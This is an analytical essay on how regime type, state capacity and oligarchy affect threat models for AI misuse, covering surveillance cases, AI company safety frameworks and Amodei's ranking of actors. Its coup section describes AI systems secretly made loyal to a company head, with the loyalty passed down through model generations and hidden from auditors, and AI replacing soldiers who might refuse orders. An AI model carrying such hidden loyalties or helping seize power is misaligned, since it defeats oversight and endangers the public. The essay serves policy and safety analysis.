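# How political regime type changes the threat from misuse of powerful AI

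## Regimes, state capacity and the parts of a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause a harm, why, by what means, against whom, and what would prevent, detect or reverse it. Researchers who study the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) write threat models for many actors, such as a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, a police force that tracks critics of the government, or a company that manipulates its own users. Many of these models are regime-agnostic, meaning they specify the AI's capabilities and the actor's resources but not the political system in which the actor operates. Political scientists use the term "regime type" for the rules for choosing, constraining and removing rulers. Writers on AI disagree about how much omitting regime type weakens a threat model.

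For example, the Chinese state-owned company Hikvision, the world's biggest surveillance camera manufacturer, sells live face recognition at very low prices, according to *Chinese CCTV is coming to a town near you*, by the British campaign group Big Brother Watch. Its networks cover government buildings, police departments, hospitals and schools in Germany, a liberal democracy, and in Australia, Britain and the United States, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Hikvision's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan*. In Xinjiang, the home region of China's Uyghur minority, Hikvision has supplied and directly operated government mass surveillance systems, some with face recognition, in and around internment camps, schools and mosques. Police in the region use the cameras to track Uyghurs.

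Suppose a weak state, with few trained police and patchy records, buys the equipment. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which vendors sell such states ready-to-run packages, so a government that could never have built China's system can buy its key components.

The hardware hardly differs between these places. The software differs somewhat. Big Brother Watch found no ethnicity-detecting cameras in use or on offer in Britain. Most of the difference is in the databases that feed the system, the people whom police may look for, and the chance that anyone can get the system removed. According to City AM's *UK should ban CCTV cameras used by Chinese government, campaigners say*, British campaigners learned through freedom of information requests that at least 275 local councils had bought Hikvision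 cameras, and publicly called for a ban. Such an open campaign is hard to imagine in Xinjiang. In the weak state, a campaign might be legal but achieve little, because the ministry that bought the cameras may not control the officers who use them.

### The parts of a threat model

Comparing regimes is easier when the threat model is split into parts. Regime type could plausibly change most of these parts, though by different amounts.

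| Part | What it covers | What regime type could change |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who causes the harm | Whether the government itself belongs on the list of suspects |
| Motive | What the actor wants | Whether a ruler fears an election, a coup or an uprising |
| Means | The AI system and its abilities | Little directly |
| Access | How the actor obtains the system and the data | Whether officials can simply order a company to hand them over |
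| Constraint | Who or what can stop the actor beforehand | The power of courts, legislatures and rival officials |
| Target | Who suffers | Which groups the law leaves unprotected |
| Detection | Who would notice, and could tell others | The freedom of journalists, auditors and opposition parties |
| Recovery | How people undo the harm | Whether voters or judges can remove the culprit and the system |

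Of the parts of a threat model, means depends least on regime type, because face-matching software compares two images the same way in Berlin and in Ürümqi. Access is less clear-cut. In his January 2026 essay *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, Dario Amodei points to non-democratic countries that produce no leading AI models but have large data centres, often built by companies from democracies. Their governments could expropriate the data centres and use the AI inside. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in where data centres go, but the mechanism is simple enough to assess without trusting him, because it requires a government that can seize foreign property without losing in court.

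Constraint, detection and recovery are the parts of a threat model that depend most directly on political institutions, but a democratic label guarantees less about them than it seems to. The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in *Contention and Democracy in Europe, 1650–2000* that in every formally democratic regime he knew of, stigmatized minorities had lacked protection from arbitrary government action. So a threat model for a democracy still needs an entry under "target". Recovery can also fail after a change of regime. Carrozza and colleagues observe that once technicians have linked a face-recognition network to a national identity database, removing it is a political and logistical challenge, even after the government that bought it has left power.

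Regime type may also affect two parts of the same threat model in opposite directions. A state that watches everybody could catch a private attacker sooner than a state that needs a warrant, but it is also a more dangerous actor itself.

### Four classes of regime

The most widely used regime data come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts rate over 600 attributes, from media censorship to the independence of judges. They rate how countries are governed in practice because constitutions can be misleading. The first article of Kazakhstan's constitution proclaims a democratic state, as Tilly pointed out in *Democracy*, but the country's president won re-election in 2005 with 91 percent of the vote.

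*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the V-Dem ratings to sort 179 countries and territories into four classes as of the end of 2025.

| Class | Definition | Number | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, plus courts, a legislature and civil liberties that constrain the executive | 31 | 7% | Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan |
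| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | 56 | 19% | United States, United Kingdom, Israel, Kenya |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive, but too little freedom of expression, freedom of association or electoral fairness to count as a democracy | 57 | 46% | Russia, Iran, Georgia, India, Uganda, Philippines |
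| Closed autocracy | No multiparty election for the executive | 35 | 28% | China, Myanmar, Vietnam |

The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than 50 years, after its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year. Papers with older data therefore use an outdated classification. For example, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a comparison of six deployed AI systems, gathered most of their sources in mid-2025 and list the United States as a liberal democracy. The score fell mostly because media freedom declined and Congress failed to hold the executive accountable, with some loss of judicial independence. The indicators for the quality of elections did not change. In the terms of the first table, constraint and detection weakened, but recovery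 through elections remained possible.

The boundaries between classes are uncertain. Nord and colleagues mark 13 democracies and 8 autocracies as too close to the dividing line to classify confidently, so the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. Near the other boundaries, the United States, Britain and Israel could still belong in the liberal class, and Iran could belong among the closed autocracies. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, who devised the four classes in 2018, found that their scheme disagreed with other datasets in 7 to 12 percent of cases, counting each country in each year as one case. In a commentary printed with the 2026 report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs arbitrary and warn that two countries in the same class may be quite different. A threat model that uses only the label "electoral democracy" discards most of what V-Dem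 measured, so the separate ratings for courts, press and legislature are usually a better input.

Ownership of surveillance equipment does not follow regime class either. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Dahua's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan* lists the United States, Vietnam, Mexico, Britain and Brazil among the countries with the most camera networks from Dahua, a Chinese competitor of Hikvision. The United States, Britain and Brazil are electoral democracies, Vietnam is a closed autocracy, and Mexico is an electoral autocracy near the democratic line.

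### Party, military and personalist rule

Political scientists also classify autocracies by who holds power within them, which V-Dem's classes do not record. In a party autocracy, the ruling party as an institution controls policy and appointments; China is the usual example. In a military autocracy, such as Myanmar, a group of officers has that control. Under personalist rule, one leader has that control, and no party or army can overrule him as an institution. Tilly's account of Kazakhstan under President Nursultan Nazarbayev fits this description. He writes that Nazarbayev put the country's oil and gas revenues under his family's control and regularly jailed potential rivals, including some of his own political and business collaborators.

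The types blend in practice, since a party leader can control so many appointments that the party stops mattering. They also don't match the V-Dem classes, because a personalist ruler may or may not hold elections. The distinction matters for a threat model because it affects who can constrain the ruler. A politburo or a council of generals can refuse a reckless order or replace the person who gave it. A personalist ruler has removed most people who could do either, though he still needs soldiers, police and officials who will obey him.

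### State capacity is a separate axis

Whether a government can carry out its decisions depends on state capacity. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, define this as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state: protecting against external threats, maintaining internal order, providing basic administration and infrastructure, and raising revenue. They divide it into extractive capacity (collecting taxes), coercive capacity (containing armed rivals and enforcing the law) and administrative capacity (competent officials, good records and reach across the territory).

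They deliberately keep state capacity separate from regime type, because how much say citizens have over a state's goals is a different question from whether the state can carry them out. They also decline to measure capacity by its effects on society, because an observer who sees no effect cannot tell whether the state chose not to act or was unable to. It is easy to confuse the two with AI as well. A capital city may lack face recognition because a court forbids it or because the police cannot keep the cameras running, and these cases call for different threat models.

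Combining regime type with state capacity gives four kinds of state, which Tilly used to explain why people protest differently in different countries. Among undemocratic states, Tilly's *Regimes and Repertoires* contrasts China, which has high capacity, with Sudan, which has low capacity. The United States is an example of a high-capacity democracy. Hanson and Sigman cite Francis Fukuyama's judgement that the American state does a limited range of things but enforces its laws very strongly within that range. Jamaica, which Tilly discusses in *Democracy*, is an example of a low-capacity democracy.

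| | Democratic | Undemocratic |
|---|---|---|
| High capacity | United States: limited scope, strong enforcement | China: no visible social movements, many local protests against predatory officials |
| Low capacity | Jamaica: voters can change the government, which struggles to control crime and its own police | Sudan: regional insurgencies and civil war |

The Jamaican evidence is two decades old but shows the type well. Elections worked, but they did not give the government control of its police. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, called the country free in 2005. It also reported that the police had one of the world's highest rates of killings per head, yet in five years the authorities had not successfully prosecuted any officer for an extrajudicial killing. Two-thirds of the firms in a United Nations survey had suffered a property crime in 2001.

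V-Dem classes both China and Sudan as closed autocracies, and both the United States and Jamaica as electoral democracies. A threat estimate based only on regime class would therefore be the same for states with very different capacities. Capacity is harder to look up than regime class, since Hanson and Sigman's estimates stop in 2015. It may also be less stable than it used to be. Carrozza and colleagues note that China built its digital tools on decades of work by neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. A government that buys a finished surveillance package gains some coercive capacity without that groundwork.

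### Why oligarchy is missing from the classes

An oligarchic actor is a person or small group whose political power rests on private wealth or on ownership of key assets, including AI systems. None of the four V-Dem classes is called "oligarchy". V-Dem assigns the classes by how rulers win office and what limits them in office, and a country can score well on both while a few rich people influence every minister. The datasets capture private power only partly. V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy requires that elected officials hold power in practice as well as on paper. One of the ten items on Freedom House's political rights checklist lists "economic oligarchies", along with the military and foreign powers, among the groups that might dominate the people.

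Tilly wrote that, apart from a few revolutionary moments, a small number of rich and well-connected men had disproportionate influence over the government in every European national regime he knew of, past or present. In autocracies, as in Kazakhstan, political office produces the wealth, while in democracies the wealth more often comes first. A threat model can cover both cases by listing the oligarch under "actor" and filling in "constraint" according to the regime.

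### Powerful AI and the systems in use today

Most of the evidence on AI and political regimes concerns cameras, databases and software that flags people, but most of the worry concerns powerful AI. Amodei uses that term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought such AI might be only one or two years away. Here, "powerful AI" means AI that matches or exceeds top human experts across most fields and can act on its own at scale.

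Current surveillance is far from that, as the police platform in Xinjiang shows. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines biometric, medical, location, electricity-use and phone data on Uyghurs, and the cameras that feed it use advanced computer vision. Yet Sania and colleagues, drawing on earlier investigations, report that simple rules determine whom the police detain. Officials enter much of the information by hand, and officers make the arrests. Powerful AI could take over the analysts' judgements and the planners' work and, if it controlled armed drones, part of the officers' work.

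This gap limits what the existing cases can prove. They are good evidence that repression does not need powerful AI, as Sania and colleagues insist, but weaker evidence about the limits of repression. If a surveillance system failed because it had too few analysts or its officers were reluctant, powerful AI might remove the cause. It may make less difference when people protest despite the surveillance because their wages are unpaid or their homes have been demolished.

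### Five views and four questions

Five views compete over what regime type contributes to a threat model.

- Capability and access matter more than regime, because a dangerous system is dangerous in anyone's hands.
- Autocracies are the main danger, since their governments already repress people and face few institutions that could stop them; Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears.
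- Authoritarian practices, meaning acts that repress people or escape accountability, appear under every regime, so analysts should study the practice and not the label.
- Weak states pose a different danger, because their governments cannot reliably control the territory, the officials or the technology they are responsible for.
- Wealthy owners and AI companies are a danger of their own under any regime, a risk that Amodei, who runs such a company, ranks fourth.

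These views can overlap. Amodei, for example, ranks democracies with advanced AI second. The remaining disagreements depend largely on four questions of fact.

- Does AI surveillance suppress dissent, or does it mostly record it?
- Does AI free rulers from the people they depend on, above all those who carry out their orders?
- Do democratic checks stop misuse by the government, or do they expose it after the damage?
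- Does an autocracy's AI endanger people outside its borders? *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Amodei, calls his argument strange on this point, because he concedes that the Chinese people themselves are the likeliest victims of their government's AI.

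## The view that capability and access matter more than regime

People who defend threat models that leave out regime type can accept that governments differ. They need only believe that safeguards should not depend on who governs, because AI systems spread and governments change.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a large file of numbers that anyone with enough computing power can copy and run. Someone who steals the weights from a company in a democracy gets the same abilities as the company's own staff, without the filters on the company's servers. Competition creates a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, if one developer pauses to add safeguards and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

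Governments can change faster than the systems they buy, as the fall in the United States' V-Dem score in 2025 shows. Suppose an AI company had given American agencies an unrestricted model in 2024, trusting Congress and the courts to prevent abuse. Those checks would have weakened within a year, and the agencies would still have the model. Slower declines can go further. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson cites Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

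The two possible mistakes are also not equally serious. A developer who wrongly distrusts a government loses a customer and may delay some useful public services, but wrongly trusting one could do irreversible harm. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seized power with advanced AI might keep it indefinitely. Developers can also test a model's capabilities before release, while there is no way to test what a government will want after two more elections.

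This reasoning works best for weapons. A pathogen does the same damage whoever releases it, so a model that helps people make one needs strong safeguards everywhere. The reasoning works less well for surveillance, where the harm depends on whom the police may look for and whether a court can stop them.

### How AI companies describe the actors

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and the safeguards each capability requires. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

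Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | Key wording | Who might cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Individuals and small teams |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
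| Misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, in high-stakes settings | Sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe" | The AI system itself |
| Automated research and development | AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams | Any user, company insiders or the AI system itself |

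None of the four thresholds mentions political repression or the seizure of power. The third refers to government as a place where companies might one day deploy AI. The fourth refers to disruption of the global balance of power, which concerns relations between states.

Anthropic's thresholds refer to states mainly as possible attackers. At the fourth threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A version history from Anthropic (2026) records a more explicit threshold from March 2025, for AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current version refers to a well-resourced team instead, and neither wording distinguishes between kinds of state.

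Anthropic's plans for testing its safeguards follow the same pattern. A goal from February 2026, archived in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an in-house method for finding ways past its filters against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic thought that success could eventually help it stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers too. But better filters against biological weapons would not stop a police ministry that buys the model openly from using it against the opposition. Anthropic does not claim that its policy covers everything, and it handles other concerns through a separate Usage Policy. Leaving repression out of the policy therefore shows what the company treats as a catastrophic risk, but doesn't prove that it ignores repression.

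The policy is more specific about people inside AI companies. For the fourth threshold, Anthropic recommends controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met this threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but it called that assessment uncertain.

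The controls on the CEO are among the industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. On its own, it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, among other things. The CEO and one other officer give final approval to the company's risk reports. The board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, see each report afterwards, but must approve it only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its competitors' models are just as risky. The trust can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports. The CEO, the person these rules most need to constrain, still has great power over how they work.

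OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a similar set of threats: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model is rated "High" in biology and chemistry, the company must add security controls and, before external release, safeguards against misuse, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains. In September 2026 the company rated a model at the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this level without mentioning an attacker, as one at which a suitably equipped model can, with no human directing it, discover "previously unknown security flaws" in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them.

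In its 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI removed persuasion, the risk closest to politics. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns it instead to the company's rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The revision also added a list of risks for further study, which includes long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological threats but not repression or coups. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but its September announcement about Astra still linked to the 2025 revision.

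### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

The Forethought report covers the threat that these thresholds leave out, an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI to do what once required many human supporters. Davidson and his co-authors consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely perpetrators. They don't single out any country, and say their account of the risk applies under any political system.

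Forethought first considers how much labour AI could supply, assuming systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots. If such AI needed no more computation than a human brain, Forethought estimates that one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison with the brain and could be wrong by a large factor, but the argument doesn't require billions of workers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the other forces stayed out.

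Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in an AXRP interview to explain how a minority can carry out a coup. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so most try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and important buildings, announce that the coup has already succeeded, and count on nobody contradicting them. When the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a varied set of AI systems would make a coup harder, Davidson replied that a plotter might need only 10 percent of them, provided the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

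The report's first risk factor is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaced these people with obedient AI would no longer face that constraint. He could ask for such AI without planning a coup, because a president often lawfully commands the armed forces and so has an ordinary reason to want military robots to obey him. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has decided which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

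The second risk factor is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Such a system could reach the armed forces.

1. The head of an AI company replaces its engineers with AI systems that obey him.
2. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into the one after it.
4. The company's AI designs military systems, which pass their safety tests and wait for his order.

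The decisive step may come years before military buyers inspect the product. The buyers may also lack AI good enough to detect a secret loyalty, especially if the company they are checking is far ahead of everyone else. In April 2025 Forethought considered it very difficult to build such a loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the work required many people and existing methods of deception were easy to discover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" as low, and that category presumably includes secret loyalties. The two assessments are compatible, since Forethought expects the danger to grow when AI takes over the work of AI researchers and few people are left to notice. Anthropic's November announcement about automated research suggests that this stage may be close.

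The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Rising costs could leave only a few companies at the frontier, and the first to automate its own research could pull far ahead. A government could also merge the leading projects for national security. Within a project, the most dangerous abilities would probably be off limits to the public and most employees, but a chief executive or head of state could demand an exemption. That person would then have better strategic advice and hacking tools than any opponent. They could also use the AI to insert secret loyalties or to work out how to get obedient systems into the army, so exclusive access makes the other two risks worse.

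Three of the report's four military routes to a coup require an army that has already deployed autonomous systems. In these, a leader can exploit a badly designed chain of command, a developer can activate a loyalty secretly built into the systems, or someone with superior cyber capabilities can hack them. In the fourth, someone builds a private force quickly and in secret, with AI designing the weapons and robots making them. Nothing like this has happened, and the report supports these routes with invented scenarios, so the evidence for each step is much weaker than the evidence on ordinary coups.

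### Why established democracies are exposed

Established democracies rarely experience military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even a country with an excellent record of military loyalty could lose this protection if it bought robots to replace its human soldiers and programmed them to obey its leader. Davidson suggests on AXRP that programming military robots to follow the president's instructions might be completely legal under current American law.

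Democracies are less secure against executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power. Davidson cites Hungary and Venezuela as examples. AI could help such a leader even without robots. Many governments have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully, for instance by enforcing minor laws only against opponents. This would raise state capacity, as the previous section uses the term, without changing the regime's formal rules. A leader could also replace reluctant officials, including those in an electoral commission, with AI that never objects or talks to journalists.

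This part of the argument only partly supports the regime-agnostic view. It gives good reasons to consider democratic leaders potential misusers of powerful AI, but those reasons come from examining what protects democracies in particular, such as loyal soldiers, independent officials and unused legal powers. An analyst who ignored these institutions would have missed the weakness.

### Safeguards that assume a constrained government

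Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that their mitigations are specific to democracies, though they think many of the principles apply more broadly. Some of the mitigations would work elsewhere, but others require institutions that an autocracy lacks or would not tolerate.

| Safeguard in the report | What it requires | Likely response of a ruler without effective checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems follow the law | Laws that the ruler cannot rewrite alone | Accepts it, since he controls the law |
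| Contracts limit how the government uses AI | Courts that enforce contracts against the government | Ignores the limits once he can do without the supplier |
| The legislature oversees AI projects and has capable AI of its own | An independent legislature | Refuses, or appoints loyal overseers |
| No individual controls enough military AI for a coup | Officials who can veto orders | Applies it to his generals and exempts himself |
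| Auditors look for secret loyalties | Access to the model, its training data and its code | Welcomes it as protection against plotters |
| The military uses AI from several developers | Several capable and independent developers | Probably welcomes it for the same reason |

The right-hand column is inferred from incentives, since no government has yet faced all of these choices. Those incentives suggest that an autocrat would accept safeguards that protect him but resist those that stop him from harming others. Audits for secret loyalties may therefore be one of the few areas where democracies and autocracies want the same thing, because an autocrat has at least as much reason as a democratic leader to fear an army that secretly obeys someone else.

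The effect of requiring AI to follow the law depends heavily on the regime. In a liberal democracy, the rule would stop military robots from helping a president illegally dissolve the legislature. Under a ruler who can ban criticism of himself by decree, it would lead AI police to arrest his critics. Laws can also be ambiguous, and some steps towards a coup may be legal. Those are problems of drafting, though, and better drafting would not help where the ruler decides what the law says.

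The idea of a coup also fits some regimes better than others. In a party autocracy, a leader with an army of loyal robots could overrule the politburo and establish personalist rule, a case Forethought's account covers well. A personalist ruler who has already removed his rivals has no need to seize power, but he could use the same robots to replace the soldiers and police he still depends on. This would not usually be called a coup, so a threat model limited to seizures of power would exclude it, even though the people living there might lose their last protection.

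Forethought concedes there is a real risk that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup would remove the safeguards first, but argues that some safeguards are hard for one person to remove. For example, a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control over AI. Both examples assume that power is divided, and a government that can seize a company's data centre without losing in court does not need to renegotiate the terms of service.

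Another reply is that nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power, so even powerful leaders have reason to support limits on everyone. This should appeal to politicians who expect to be in opposition some day, but much less to a ruler who intends never to leave office.

The best reply to the objection that safeguards can be removed is that many people who might seize power are opportunists. They would not plan a coup from scratch but might take an easy opening, so even a removable safeguard could prevent many attempts. This could hold under any regime, but someone has to install the safeguard before the opening appears. Where a single leader controls both the government and the AI companies, that leader would have to install it.

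Anthropic's policy runs into the same difficulty at the international level. For its fourth threshold, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Actors bound by such rules need not count as threats to each other's models. As written, this standard depends on whether an actor has accepted the rules, however its country is governed. But a promise is credible only if someone can detect and penalize violations. In a liberal democracy, journalists, courts and opposition parties could help do this. A closed autocracy would have to admit foreign inspectors or accept some other outside check to be equally credible.

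## The view that autocracies are the main danger

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, and that they would keep going even if every company in a democracy stopped. He concluded that democracies should build powerful AI first and deny the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) the chips it would need to overtake them.

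### The argument step by step

1. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there are often limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be.
2. Powerful AI could do the same work without refusing.
3. A government that has strong AI, already runs a surveillance state and faces few legal limits has the clearest path to this kind of rule.
4. The same AI would give its owner power over other countries. Amodei compares a war between a country that has it and one that doesn't to a war between humans and mice.
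5. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

Together, these steps lead to what Amodei fears most, a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship. The first three steps don't depend on the last two. If several powers had equally good AI, none could conquer the others, but each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with. Amodei compares this to the rival blocs in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

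The argument depends most on its second step, which is a prediction, since no government has yet replaced its police with AI. That step also requires the AI to obey. Amodei describes AI systems elsewhere in the essay as unpredictable and difficult to control, so an autocrat who replaced reluctant officers with AI might find that it is unreliable too.

Amodei worries about different actors when the danger is mass destruction rather than a seizure of power. Someone who wants to seize power has to overcome everyone else, so the strongest actors matter most. A pathogen is much easier to release than to stop, so the many small actors matter most when the danger is mass destruction. This helps explain how Anthropic can base its foreign policy positions on regime type but ignore regime type in its thresholds for biological weapons.

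### Four tools

Amodei lists four uses of AI that he thinks tend to favour autocracies. All four could also tempt elected governments, so he proposes limits for democracies too.

| Tool | What powerful AI could do for an autocrat | Amodei's limit for democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Run millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen | Allow for defence, with great caution and oversight that may extend beyond the executive |
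| Surveillance | Break into almost any computer, read the world's messages and list people who disagree with the government, even if they never said so | No mass surveillance at home |
| Propaganda | Give people AI companions that study them for years and gradually shape their opinions | No mass propaganda at home |
| Strategic advice | Plan diplomacy, war and economic policy, and improve the other three tools | Allow for defence, with great care and guardrails |

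His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He doubts that existing law is enough to enforce this rule. In the United States, for example, the government could probably record every conversation in a public place without violating the constitution. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and estimate how loyal each speaker is.

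His main fear about weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", which is also the concern behind AI-enabled coups. This fear applies to democracies as much as to autocracies.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the list is too mild, given how powerful the AI is assumed to be. If an AI could break into any computer in the world, he writes, surveillance should be far down the list of worries. Governments already use AI for surveillance, while the drone army and such a hacking system would require powerful AI.

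### The ranking of actors

Amodei ranks actors by their access to AI, the political power they start with and their history of repression.

| Rank | Actor | Reason for concern | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The CCP | China is second in AI and the country likeliest to overtake the United States, and its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state | Very little, since citizens have no say in what the government does |
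| 2 | Democracies with advanced AI | The tools need so few operators that leaders could get around the usual safeguards, some of which are already eroding | Laws and norms against turning the army and intelligence services on the population |
| 3 | Non-democratic countries with large data centres | The government could seize the data centres and run the AI inside | Most cannot develop leading models, and most are less repressive than China |
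| 4 | AI companies | They control models and data centres, have the most expertise and can influence up to hundreds of millions of users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do is illegal |

Amodei's ranking depends mostly on access to AI, and regime type mainly decides the order of the two leading countries. A ranking by regime type alone would put every autocracy ahead of every democracy. North Korea is more repressive than most of the countries in third place, but Amodei sets it aside because it has no significant AI industry. His position is therefore closer than his language about autocracy suggests to the view that capability and access matter most.

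A dispute in the United States gives some support to the view that democracies are less dangerous than autocracies. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, 2026) recounts that the government told agencies to phase out Anthropic's products after the company insisted on keeping its AI out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. This shows that an elected government may reject a supplier's limits, though it doesn't prove that the government planned either use. But the company could refuse publicly and stay in business, which shows a difference between democracies and autocracies.

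Zvi Mowshowitz questions the top and bottom of the ranking. He thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others, and he calls it "curious" that the head of an AI company puts AI companies last.

### From the essay to a policy

In May 2026, Anthropic turned this argument into policy proposals for the US government. Its paper *2028* describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models by 2028, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese state adopts them faster, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries. Anthropic estimated that the American lead at the time of publication was "at least several months".

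The plan depends on "compute", meaning the advanced chips that developers need to train and run AI. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps, which found that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as its American competitor Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms, so Anthropic expects a lead in chips to become a growing lead in AI.

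The company wants three changes in policy.

- Stop Chinese labs from smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres or buying the equipment to make them. American prosecutors have charged three people, one of them a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- Punish distillation attacks, in which a lab uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a model's answers and train its own model on them.
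- Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips during 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had officials consider licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences when the customer's parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the customer is. Chinese companies could still use advanced chips remotely until the US government closed that loophole on 16 November, as McQue reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

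The November rule restricts exports to data centres that sell "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Iran and Russia, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Many autocracies buy American weapons, so this rule, the closest to Amodei's proposal, sorts countries by their relations with the United States rather than by regime type.

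### The evidence on Chinese safety testing

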